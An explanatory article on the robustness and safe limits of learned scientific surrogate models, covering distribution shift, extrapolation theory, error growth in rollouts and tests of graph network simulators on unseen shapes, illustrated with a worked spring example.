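# Robustness and safe limits of learned scientific models

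## What robustness and safe limits mean for a learned scientific model

A learned scientific model is a model of a natural or engineered system, built by fitting to data. In the conventional approach, an engineer writes down equations for how forces, heat or fluids behave, and a program called a solver computes the answer. To build a learned model, the engineer instead collects many examples of inputs and their outcomes, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to those outcomes. If the examples come from a slow simulation or a costly experiment, and the model is then used in its place, the model is called a surrogate.

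Scientists usually build learned scientific models for speed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, based on workshops held in summer 2022, describes SGTC, a surrogate for a simulation of fusion plasma. It runs over 5,000 times faster than the original code, which could make real-time prediction possible. In cosmology, comparing theory with a sky survey can take thousands or millions of runs of a very large simulation, and surrogates for the statistics needed cut the computing time by a factor of more than a billion. For climate, the report proposes surrogates at least a thousand times faster than the full model, so that scientists could run huge sets of simulations and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results.

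Many learned models predict only one short step ahead. To predict further, the user repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as the next input. This process is called a rollout, and errors can accumulate along it. A physics foundation model is a large model pretrained on many kinds of physical simulation so that others can reuse it on new kinds.

All of these models depend on their data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) lists bias, noise, unknown transformations and changes in distribution among the variations that scientific applications encounter. It describes many of its own applications as "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal.

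### Training data, held-out tests and distribution shift

The training distribution is the range of cases that the training data came from, together with how often each kind of case occurs. Developers usually set part of the data aside before fitting, then compare the model's predictions with it. The resulting accuracy figure, which is the one most papers report, measures how well the model does on new cases from the same source. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases the model is used on. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a model trained on patients at a few hospitals and then used at many. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports that such shifts can substantially degrade performance.

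A spring is enough to show how. Suppose the true force needed to compress a certain spring by x metres is

F(x) = 100x + 10,000x³ newtons.

An engineer who does not know this formula measures the force at many evenly spaced positions between 0 and 0.05 m and fits a straight line through zero. The least-squares slope is the integral of x·F(x) over that range divided by the integral of x², or 100 + 10,000 × (3/5) × 0.05² = 115 newtons per metre. On held-out measurements from the same range, the line's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.19 N, for forces up to 6.25 N, which makes it a good model for many purposes.

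| Compression (m) | True force (N) | Fitted line (N) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 14% high |
| 0.03 | 3.27 | 3.45 | 6% high |
| 0.05 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 8% low |
| 0.06 | 8.16 | 6.90 | 15% low |
| 0.10 | 20 | 11.5 | 43% low |
| 0.20 | 100 | 23 | 77% low |

At 0.2 m the error is 77 N, about 400 times the typical error in the held-out test. The cubic term supplies only a fifth of the force at the edge of the data but four fifths of it at 0.2 m. Making a model larger does not by itself fix this. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) point out in *TrustMix* that fully connected neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, tend to continue a linear trend outside their training range. They add that such a network's stated uncertainty is not guaranteed to grow there.

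The spring itself has not changed between 0.05 m and 0.2 m. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives this definition and notes that some work also assumes the training data cover the whole region where the test inputs fall. If inputs near 0.05 m are more common among the engineer's users than in the training data, the line's typical error rises towards 0.5 N but not beyond it. At 0.2 m the assumption fails, and the data alone set no upper limit on the error.

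In the other main kind of shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so an input identical to one in the training data now has a different outcome. Adding more data like the original training data cannot help with this kind of shift.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training distribution. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) connects such inputs with test conditions that differ from those the training data represent. The input can contain a new value, such as a compression of 0.2 m, or a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the model also takes in temperature, and the engineer happened to record small compressions on warm days and large ones on cold days. A large compression on a warm day then combines two familiar values that never occurred together in the training data, so checking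 each value separately would not flag it.

An unmodelled object, one that the input cannot represent, is harder to handle than either. If somebody mounts a rubber block beside the spring, the block affects the force, but the model has no input for it, and x still looks ordinary. If the engineer had included an input for "block present", the same event would have been a new value of that input. So whether a change counts as a shift in the inputs or in the relation depends partly on which inputs the model takes.

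### Three demands under one name

Hornischer writes that robustness, when it is defined at all, usually refers to some form of immunity to distribution shift. He also quotes a more general definition of robustness as the relative stability of some target under specific interventions on something else. This definition is abstract, but applying it requires saying what should stay stable and under which interventions. In practice, people ask for at least three separate things.

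The strictest requirement is that the model stays accurate. US policy documents rely on a definition of this kind, found in the trustworthiness chapter of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, takes its wording from an international vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, and defines a robust system as one that can maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The straight line meets this definition for compressions up to 0.05 m but fails it badly for compressions up to 0.2 m. The definition doesn't say which circumstances count, so a claim of robustness means little unless the circumstances are specified.

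NIST also notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, as they are in the spring example. If the engineer spreads the measurements over 0 to 0.2 m and fits a straight line again, the slope becomes 340. The prediction at 0.2 m improves from 23 to 68 N, but the prediction at 0.05 m becomes 17 N, where the true value is 6.25 N. A straight line cannot follow the curve, so the wider data reduce the error at large displacements and increase it at small ones. A model with a cubic term could fit both, so the tension here comes from the model's form.

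A weaker requirement is that accuracy falls gradually. The ISO/IEC vocabulary treats this as part of resilience, and says a resilient system can "degrade safely and gracefully" when it has to. Judged only by its error, the line does degrade gradually, from 8% to 15% to 43%. A user who knew that the spring was a centimetre past the recorded range could allow for the error.

Ziomek and colleagues use "graceful degradation" for something else. Their method blends the model's predicted distribution with a second one that the user chooses in advance, and the weight on the model shrinks as the input moves away from the training data:

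p(y|x) = T(x) · p_model(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y|x).

T(x) runs from 1 (full trust) towards 0. If the user has no better knowledge, the fallback distribution takes its mean and spread from the model's own predictions on the training data. For the spring, those are 2.9 N and 1.7 N. At 0.2 m, far from the training data, the method's prediction would therefore drift towards 2.9 N, which is further from the true 100 N than the plain line's prediction. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method guarantees a sensible choice of fallback. The method does guarantee that the assumption is explicit, and an engineer who knows that springs stiffen could build that into the fallback.

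The third demand is that failure be visible. Flagging an unfamiliar input meets this demand even if the prediction is worthless. The flag doesn't settle what to predict instead, so Ziomek and colleagues treat that question separately. A monitor is a check that runs beside the model and raises such flags. Error bars can also help make failure visible. Their quality is measured by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. Suppose the engineer attaches error bars of plus or minus 0.5 N to the line. Coverage is then 100% up to 0.05 m and zero beyond that, but the output doesn't show the change.

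Another use of "robustness" can mislead readers who move between fields. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, defines robustness as consistency between training and test results, and accepts that a model that does very poorly on both still counts as robust. A spring model that is wrong by half everywhere would therefore count as robust. A robustness claim in this sense is useful to an engineer only when it comes with an error figure.

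A model with a low measured error can still fail on inputs similar to its training data. *Scientific AI Systems Require Domain-Aware Robustness Validation* reports tests in climate modelling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics and wireless communications. In all five fields, small, structured changes to the input could destabilise predictions, even in models with high accuracy under normal conditions. Because these changes were constructed deliberately, the tests show that such inputs exist, but not how often nature or a worn sensor produces them.

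### Applicability domain and safe limits

A model's applicability domain is the set of inputs for which its predictions are considered reliable. The term comes from chemistry, where models predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure. Under OECD guidance, a model should have a clearly defined domain before a regulator relies on it. There are many ways to compute the domain, from simple ranges to distances from the training data.

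Whether a model is reliable depends on how much error is tolerable. If the engineer can accept errors of 0.5 N, the domain of the straight line is 0 to 0.05 m. With a tolerance of 0.25 N, the domain ends at about 0.045 m, inside the range of the data. With a tolerance of 1 N, the line would stay within it up to about 0.057 m, but the engineer has no measurements there to support that claim.

A stated domain also helps to show whether a bad prediction is the fault of the model or its user. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) describes tests that change an input in a way that should change the output by a known rule. The tests report both whether the model broke the rule and whether the case lay inside the domain where the rule applies. One surrogate had a median error of about 2% for a single step on familiar data. Mirroring its input should have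 mirrored its output, but the surrogate violated that symmetry by roughly an order of magnitude. This was a fault in the model, unlike the line's failure at 0.2 m, where the fault lay with whoever used it outside its domain.

Safe limits are the stated inputs, outputs and uses within which a system may act, together with what it must do outside them. In the ISO/IEC wording that NIST quotes, a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", bring about a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment, so somebody has to define those conditions. Under robustness, NIST also asks that a system minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting, although a system can do this by declining to predict. The fallback is whatever then takes over, whether the solver, a person or a shutdown. TrustMix's fallback distribution refers only to a substitute prediction. A revision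 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is in progress, according to the framework's site. The changes that the White House asked for in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes affects the definitions given here.

Robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Suppose an alarm is set to sound when the line predicts a force above 6 N on the spring. The true force reaches 6 N at about 0.0486 m of compression, but the line predicts 6 N only at 0.0522 m. Between those two points the alarm stays silent when it should sound, and part of that range lies within the applicability domain, where the model is performing as specified. Now suppose a system uses the same poor line but stops the machine at 0.045 m and never acts on a prediction beyond it. The model is no more robust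 than before, but the alarm's failure can no longer hurt anyone in this way. This is why Sinha and colleagues argue for considering the whole system, whereas much of the machine learning literature studies how unfamiliar data affects a model in isolation.

### A sensor, a stop and a load cell

The simplest safe limit for the spring is a range check that rejects any x outside 0 to 0.05 m, such as the compression of 0.2 m. The check does little or nothing about three other problems that are just as common in a workshop.

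Suppose the position sensor slips in its mount and reads 0.005 m too high. Every prediction rises by 115 × 0.005 = 0.575 N, three times the typical error in the held-out test. At a true compression of 0.03 m, the sensor reads 0.035 m and the line predicts 4.03 N, but the true force is 3.27 N. The range check passes this reading and every other one until the true compression exceeds 0.045 m. It then raises a flag even though the spring is still within its limits. At a true compression of 0.05 m, the offset nearly cancels the line's own error, so the check rejects a prediction that is only 0.08 N off (6.33 N against a true 6.25 N).

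Now suppose someone corrects the sensor and fits a rubber stop that the spring meets at 0.04 m. The stop adds 2,000 newtons for each further metre of compression, so the total force at 0.045 m is 15.4 N. The line still gives 5.2 N. The relation between position and force has changed, but x is still 0.045, so no check on x alone can detect the change. A second measurement, such as a force reading taken in place, would detect it.

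The last problem arises before the model is fitted. The load cell, the sensor that measured the forces for the training data, reads 10% low. The fitted slope is then 103.5 instead of 115, and at 0.05 m the line predicts 5.18 N when the true force is 6.25 N, an error of 17%. The engineer runs the held-out test with the same load cell, which records 5.63 N at that point. The line therefore appears to be 8% off, exactly as with a good cell, and the typical error in newtons is slightly smaller than before, so the test doesn't reveal the fault. ISO/IEC's definition of accuracy, which NIST also quotes, allows for this because it refers to closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true", and here the accepted values are wrong. Only an independent check, such as hanging a calibrated weight on the cell, will reveal the error.

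### What kind of evidence answers which question

No single method, including a test score, can settle all of this. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on the robustness of neural networks, distinguishes showing statistically that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions from proving it. The draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, assigns formal methods to conditions that vary locally and treats statistical methods as a complement.

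For the spring, theory gives a conditional bound. If the stiffness stays between 100 and 1,300 newtons per metre from 0.05 to 0.2 m, the force at 0.2 m must lie between 21 and 201 N. This holds for every spring that meets the condition, but the range is far too wide to design with. An experiment gives a precise number for one arrangement. With one particular stop bolted on and the spring pressed to 0.045 m, the reading is 15.4 N, but this doesn't test the next stop, which is made of a different rubber. An audit examines the data and the test. It is the natural way to catch a calibration error in the load cell, because someone has to ask when the cell was last calibrated and whether the test used the same one. Observation in daily use shows which problems occur and how often, including ones nobody thought to try on the bench. However, it is slow to reveal rare events, and it requires a trustworthy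 force reading for comparison, which is often what the model was meant to replace.

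## What mathematics can guarantee

Theorems about learned models have the same form as the bound on the spring's force at 0.2 m. Their conclusions hold for every system that meets their conditions, but someone still has to check whether a particular system does.

### Error when the domain changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as an alarm that either sounds or stays silent. By a domain they mean a distribution of inputs together with the rule that gives the right answer for each. For every model in a chosen family,

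error in use ≤ error in the training domain + ½d + λ.

A held-out test estimates the error in the training domain. The distance d compares the training inputs with the new ones only by how often two models from the family disagree on each. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single model in the family can achieve. When d is estimated from a finite sample of inputs, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

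The proof compares the model with the best joint model. Wherever the model is wrong in the new domain, either the best joint model is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the new domain than in the training domain. In the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

The engineer can estimate d without knowing the right answers by labelling the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most families, so in practice people approximate. Estimating λ, however, requires right answers. In the earlier example of the 6 N alarm, suppose the engineer chooses the compression above which it sounds. The right threshold is 0.0486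 m, but once someone fits the rubber stop, the force passes 6 N at 0.0406 m. If users spread their compressions evenly between 0 and 0.05 m both before and after, then d is zero, and so is the alarm's error in the training domain. Yet with the stop in place, the alarm wrongly stays silent in 16% of cases. λ accounts for all of that error, because the error rates with and without the stop add up to at least 16% at any threshold.

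The engineer cannot detect this from the compressions alone. To estimate λ, the engineer needs force readings taken with the stop in place, and with enough of those it would be simpler to measure the alarm's error directly. So in practice, people who use the bound assume that λ is small.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the stop is removed and users compress the spring only between 0.1 and 0.2 m. Two thresholds, one at 0.07 m and one above 0.2 m, disagree on every new input and on none of the old ones, so ½d equals 1 and the bound does not rule out the alarm being wrong every time. But the alarm is right every time, because all compressions in this range produce forces above 6 N.

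Similar bounds exist for models that predict numbers. They add a penalty to the training-domain error, based on the distance between the training distribution and the distribution in use. This is often the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such bounds are informative only for small shifts. If each of a model's n inputs ranges from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 + δ in use, the distance grows in proportion to δ√n. With 100 inputs, extending each range by 10% gives a distance comparable to the original range of one input. More training data reduces the training-domain error but does not reduce the penalty.

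### What a network does beyond its data

A bound on distance treats the model almost as a black box, but other theory describes the shape a fitted network takes outside its data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network becomes linear along every ray from the origin. At distance t along the ray, the slope of its predictions differs from a fixed value by at most order 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, random starting weights with a particular scaling, and training in infinitesimally small steps.

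Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ones, with two or four layers and various widths. They tested more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each, they fitted straight lines to the predictions along 5,000 random directions, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. In practice, a network's predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs move outside the training data.

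The theorem does not determine the slope. A network that has learned the spring's force perfectly up to 0.05 m and continues in a straight line at the slope there, 175 newtons per metre, would predict 8.0 N at 0.06 m, 2% below the true 8.16 N. Its prediction would be 25% low at 0.1 m, and at 0.2 m it would predict 32.5 N where the true force is 100 N. A straight continuation is harmless if the true relation is also straight in that direction or bends little over that distance. Xu and colleagues found that their networks could not extrapolate quadratic, cosine or square-root functions.

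Even when the relation is linear, the training data must be varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear targets, the network converges to the right function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant or confined some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Correlated inputs cause the same problem, as in the engineer's records of compression and temperature.

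One remedy is to put the non-linear part into the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, the networks failed on masses and distances outside the training range. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of objects, the mass multiplied by the separation vector and divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, but it left a nearly linear function to learn, and extrapolation improved. An engineer could do the same for the spring by supplying x³ as a second input. A least-squares fit of two coefficients to exact readings below 0.05 m would then recover the formula and predict 100 N at 0.2 m. A ReLU network with the same two inputs would not be guaranteed to do so, because the pairs (x, x³) all lie on one curve and leave most directions uncovered. In both cases, the engineer has to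 know that the spring has a cubic term.

As inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions can also drift towards a constant instead of continuing linearly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) often saw this drift in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested networks on images and text. These have far more inputs than the one, two or eight in Xu and colleagues' tests of simple functions. The constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, that is the average training output, 2.8 N for the spring. The drift apparently occurs because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominate. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as inputs constructed to fool the network, and say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs. A simulated flow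 field has as many inputs as an image, but their eight datasets include no simulations, so it is hard to say which pattern a surrogate for such a field would follow.

### Recent theory for neural operators

Many surrogates for physical simulations are neural operators, which map one function to another, for example the permeability at every point of a porous rock to the pressure at every point. The survey *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) notes that extrapolation always requires assumptions about the structure of the solution beyond the training data. *Extending Neural Operators* (2026), which develops theory for inputs outside the training set, adds that most current methods depend strongly on the training distribution.

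Adcock and colleagues assume that the target is holomorphic, which means so smooth that its values on any small interval determine it wherever it can be continued. In principle, its values in the training range therefore determine its values outside. But small errors inside the range can become enormous outside it. For example, suppose a polynomial is fitted between −1 and 1 to 1/(x + 3), which blows up at x = −3. For predictions out to x = ±2, each additional degree multiplies the bound on the polynomial's own error by roughly 0.64, but also multiplies the possible amplification of errors in the data by 3.7. An engineer with noisy readings therefore has to use a low degree.

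With many inputs the trade-off is milder. Adcock and colleagues consider functions that depend more and more smoothly on their later inputs. If the function is smooth enough for the enlarged range, the largest error anywhere in that range is at most of order

(m / log⁴m)^(1 − 1/p), plus a term for errors in the data,

where m is the number of training examples and p, between 0 and 1, is smaller for smoother functions. With p = ½ the error falls almost as fast as 1/m. It makes no difference how often each input occurs in use, as long as all of them stay in the range. Where the older bounds add a penalty for distance, this one multiplies the training-domain error by a constant, so better training also reduces the error outside. If the range widens by the same factor in every input, the guaranteed rate is as fast as inside the training range.

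In experiments, errors fell more slowly outside the training range. On a standard test function that models an electrical circuit, an ordinary network's error fell roughly as m^(−0.4) within the training range and as m^(−0.19) over a range 30% wider. Halving the error therefore takes about six times as much data within the training range and about 38 times as much over the wider one. Adcock and colleagues also trained Fourier neural operators, which are widely used, on smooth inputs and tested them on rougher ones, for seepage through porous material and two-dimensional fluid flow. Errors again kept falling as they added data, but more slowly for rougher inputs.

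An error can be large even while it is falling. *From Theory to Application* (2025) reports tests of three neural operators on inputs from two shifted distributions. For the Poisson equation, which describes steady diffusion among other things, errors were between 13.5% and 34.1% on the nearer distribution and above 100% on the farther one. For two elasticity problems, errors were between about 13% and 25% on the nearer distribution and above 50% on the farther one.

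The theorems of Adcock and colleagues also leave out much of what practitioners do. They cover specially constructed networks, not Fourier neural operators, and the construction requires knowing the range of the inputs in advance. They require bounded training inputs, but the researchers used Gaussian inputs, which are unbounded, in their own operator experiments. The theory doesn't cover extrapolation in time or the prediction of new equations that people hope for from physics foundation models.

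For one narrow class of problems the error can be worked out exactly. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, treat Poisson-type equations, and restrict the model to a filter that multiplies each spatial pattern in the input by a learned number h. The correct multiplier for a pattern with eigenvalue λᵢ (larger for finer patterns, and unrelated to the λ above) is 1/λᵢ. The squared error, measured in the energy of the solution, is then

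Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² |fᵢ|²,

where fᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the input. Say the filter has h = 0.99 at λᵢ = 1, where the right value is 1, and h = 0.02 at λᵢ = 100, where the right value is 0.01. An input made only of the fine pattern then produces ten times the error of an equally strong input made only of the coarse one. A filter trained mostly on coarse inputs could do well in a held-out test and still have this fault. Dong and Cheng can calculate the error without solving for the true answer because they know the equation, and with it the right multiplier for every pattern. In four controlled experiments, a measure based on this formula consistently predicted the error, while measures that ignored the particular input could mislead.

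### Errors that grow along a rollout

In a rollout the model itself produces the unfamiliar inputs, since each prediction becomes the next input. Let e be the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let L be the system's sensitivity, so that two states a certain distance apart are at most L times that distance apart one step later. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) After one step the error is at most e. During the second step the system stretches this to at most Le, and the model adds up to e again. After t steps the error is at most

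e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)) = e(L^t − 1)/(L − 1),

or te if L is exactly 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an earlier bound of this kind for models that predict probability distributions. With e = 0.01 the formula gives:

| Sensitivity L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

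If L is below 1, the system damps old errors and the bound levels off, but if L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Halving e halves the bound at every step, but with L = 1.1 this delays the bound from reaching a given level by only about seven steps. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) stresses that L is a property of the true dynamics, so better training cannot lower it. Even with a perfect model, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 1.17 in 50 steps when L = 1.1.

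The bound is a worst-case limit rather than a forecast. It assumes that each new error has its maximum size and points in the direction the system stretches most, and that no errors cancel. If L is 1 and the 50 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.07, while the bound is 0.50. The bound also doesn't account for the natural range that many quantities have. If a quantity and the model's output both always lie between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1, even when the formula gives 11.6.

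The true error can also exceed the calculated figure. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the limit e must hold at the states the rollout visits. A held-out test measures single-step errors at true states, usually as an average rather than a maximum. Once the rollout drifts into states unlike the training data, the model may make errors of 0.1 per step, and a calculation that assumed 0.01 would no longer apply.

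*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using the learned model's sensitivity in place of the true system's. The single-step limit then needs to hold only along the true path, where a held-out test can check it. Developers can also influence the learned model's sensitivity, for instance by training with added noise. However, a learned model can be more sensitive than the system it imitates, which makes the bound larger.

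A model can avoid feeding its output back by predicting the distant state in one step. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) finds that this direct prediction has the tighter bound when its error grows more slowly with distance than the sum above. Such slow growth is plausible for L above 1, but the paper leaves the question to experiment for L below 1.

### Information that the input lacks

So far the right answer has always depended on things the model can see. Now let a hidden object be present in 10% of cases, and let it raise the output by 10 units. Assume the visible inputs contain no trace of the object and the model predicts everything else perfectly. To minimise squared error, the best it can do is add the average shift, 1 unit, to every prediction. It is then 1 unit too high in 90% of cases and 9 units too low in the rest, so its root-mean-square error is

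√(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9²) = 3.

An unobserved object that is present with probability q and shifts the output by s leaves a root-mean-square error of s√(q(1 − q)). Statisticians call this irreducible error. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the average shift more precise, and neither a larger network nor a built-in conservation law can reveal whether the object is present.

A new measurement can lower the smallest achievable error. If a detector finds nine out of ten of these objects and never gives a false alarm, that error falls from 3 to about 1. Visible inputs correlated with the object also lower it, but by less.

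The error of 3 also depends on the object being as common in use as in training. If its share rises to 50%, the model that always adds 1 unit has an error of 6.4, while the best possible error at that share is 5. If the training data contained no such objects, the model adds nothing, and a held-out test from the same source shows no error. The first time such an object appears in use, the prediction is off by 10 units.

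### Whether a real case meets the conditions

Most of these conditions concern every possible input, but data cover only some inputs. For example, one can estimate the sensitivity L by comparing pairs of nearby states and taking the largest ratio. This can underestimate L, because the true maximum may lie between or beyond those pairs. An engineer who had readings of the spring only below 0.04 m would conclude that the force rises by at most 148 newtons per metre, but the figure is 2,148 once the spring meets the rubber stop. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) therefore treats its measured sensitivity as a practical monitor, not a certified constant. Conformal prediction, a method for setting error bars with guaranteed coverage, also relies on the calibration data matching the cases met in use.

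A model may still work where a guarantee no longer applies. For one family of test functions, the theory of Adcock and colleagues guarantees convergence only up to an input range about 1.34 times as wide as in training. Their polynomial fits kept improving with more data at 1.6 and 1.8 times the training width. The theory's condition is sufficient for convergence but may be stricter than necessary.

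Known equations can sometimes substitute for data. Mathematicians have proved that the solution depends holomorphically on the coefficients for several families of equations, including those for diffusion and heat flow. This is good support for a surrogate that only has to reproduce a solver for such an equation. It is weaker support for predictions about a real wall or pipe, which may contain a crack or an air gap that the equation omits. Only a measurement on the object itself can rule that out.

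## Simulation tests with unseen objects, shapes and materials

Researchers know exactly what a simulated wall contains, while a real wall may have a crack that nobody knows about. They can therefore add an object to a simulation, run the solver, and compare a learned model's prediction with the solver's output at every point. The model's accuracy with the added object depends first of all on how it represents a scene.

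### How a graph network simulator works

Graph network simulators are surrogates that represent a scene as points joined by links. For sand or dough, the points are particles. For a beam or a rubber sheet, they are the corners of a mesh, the net of small cells on which a solver works. Manoharan, Iqbal and Kumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators*, describe such a simulator for collapsing columns of soil-like grains. It predicts one time step as follows:

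1. Each point gets a list of numbers that describe, for example, its recent motion.
2. The program links every pair of points closer together than a set radius and gives each link the relative position of its two ends. It redraws the links at every step, because grains change neighbours.
3. For each link, a small neural network turns the numbers of the link and its two ends into a message.
4. Each point adds up the messages on its links, and another small network uses the sum to update the point's numbers.
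5. After several rounds of messages, a last network turns each point's numbers into an acceleration, which gives the new positions.

A rollout repeats all this, 400 times in the case of the grains. Dahlinger, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *MaNGO*, write one round of messages for a link e between points v and w as

m_e ← f(m_e, m_v, m_w), then m_v ← g(m_v, sum of the m_e on all links of v).

The simulator applies the same f to every link and the same g to every point, so it accepts any number of points in any arrangement. For such a model, a new shape is mostly a new arrangement of neighbourhoods like those in its training data.

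More training data cannot help a simulator predict the effects of some unseen objects. Ren, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *GPWM*, ran GNS, a graph network simulator from 2020, with its published settings of a 0.015 m connection radius and ten rounds of messages. With these settings, information can travel at most 0.15 m in one step and cannot cross an empty gap wider than 0.015 m. If a magnet is 5 cm from a steel ball with only air in between, no chain of links connects them, even if the scene includes the magnet's points. GNS therefore could not predict the pull, however much data it was trained on.

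Leaving a property out of the input causes the same problem. Manoharan and colleagues first trained a simulator on a single material. It stayed accurate in a larger domain with more grains but failed when the grains were rougher or stickier, because its input didn't distinguish one material from another. They cite a review which found that most work on graph network simulators in mechanics leaves material properties out of the input.

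### New shapes and more objects

GPWM also represents scenes as particles, but it replaces the fixed links with a transformer, a network that learns which particles should exchange information. In one test setting, elastic, plasticine-like and sandy objects of 1,024 particles each drop onto a tabletop. Ren and colleagues trained on scenes with one to four objects and tested on scenes with up to seven, using both familiar and new shapes. Each model received the first four frames and the material properties, then predicted the next 45 frames, or just under two seconds. The table gives the average distance, in millimetres, between predicted and true particle positions.

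| Model | 1–4 objects, familiar shapes | 1–4 objects, new shapes | 5–7 objects, familiar shapes | 5–7 objects, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNS | 96.8 | 97.2 | 100.9 | 97.6 |
| PhysCtrl | 48.5 | 53.0 | 122.7 | 120.9 |
| GPWM, trained on falling objects only | 37.5 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| GPWM, trained on six settings | 39.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 47.5 |

New shapes alone raise the error of the specialised GPWM by 7% and that of PhysCtrl, an earlier model that generates particle motion, by 9%. Extra objects with familiar shapes raise the error more, by 20% for GPWM and 153% for PhysCtrl. One possible reason is that PhysCtrl lets every particle exchange information with every other. A scene of seven objects has 7,168 particles, while the training scenes had at most 4,096. At its finest level, GPWM limits the exchange to particles of the same object. This explanation is a guess, since the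 two models differ in many other ways.

GNS's error hardly changes from column to column, so GNS is the most robust model in the table if robustness only means consistency. But its error is more than twice GPWM's in every column.

The models receive every particle of every object, labelled by object, which makes the tests easier. Ren and colleagues also reconstructed objects from single photographs and used GPWM to predict how they would fall. They had to assign the materials themselves, and the results are pictures with no error value.

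### New shapes for a flow

In fluid tests, the new shape is often the container's, which affects the flow everywhere inside. An early test, from 2020, used a multigrid network, which works on coarse and fine grids together. Its developers trained it on flow past a single cylinder. It worked with two obstacles but failed in an L-shaped channel, because all the flow in the training data ran in one direction. The fluid changes direction at the bend, although the physics stays the same.

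Researchers have since tried to make models depend less on such accidents of the training data. *Structure-Preserving Learning Improves Geometry Generalization in Neural PDEs* (Shaffer, Koohy and colleagues, 2026) introduces Geo-NeW, a model that describes each point of a domain by features such as its distance from the walls and how heat would spread from it. Rotating the domain does not change these features.

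Geo-NeW also has conservation laws built in. A common alternative is to add a penalty during training that discourages violations, but a model trained in this way can still break the law on unfamiliar inputs. Geo-NeW divides the domain into 16 or 32 overlapping regions, and a network computes the flow J_ij from region i to region j for any candidate solution u. The form of the network forces J_ij = −J_ji, so whatever leaves one region enters another. A solver then looks for the u at which the flows balance in every region:

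Σ_j J_ij(u) = s_i,

where s_i is whatever a source adds inside region i. However poorly the network fits the data, nothing can appear or vanish between regions. The designers also cap how strongly the computed flows may respond to changes in u, because this guarantees that the balance has exactly one solution.

Boundary conditions are simpler to build in. If the fluid must stand still at a wall, the program sets the velocity there to zero and solves only for the interior. On one flow benchmark, Geo-NeW's boundary error was exactly zero, while a comparable network without the built-in structure had errors of 0.2% to 0.8%.

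A prediction can obey a conservation law and still be wrong. If 10 litres a second enter a pipe that splits into two equal branches, the correct prediction is 5 litres a second in each, but a prediction of 7 and 3 also conserves mass. Building conservation laws into a model therefore rules out some errors, but we need tests to measure how much this improves its predictions.

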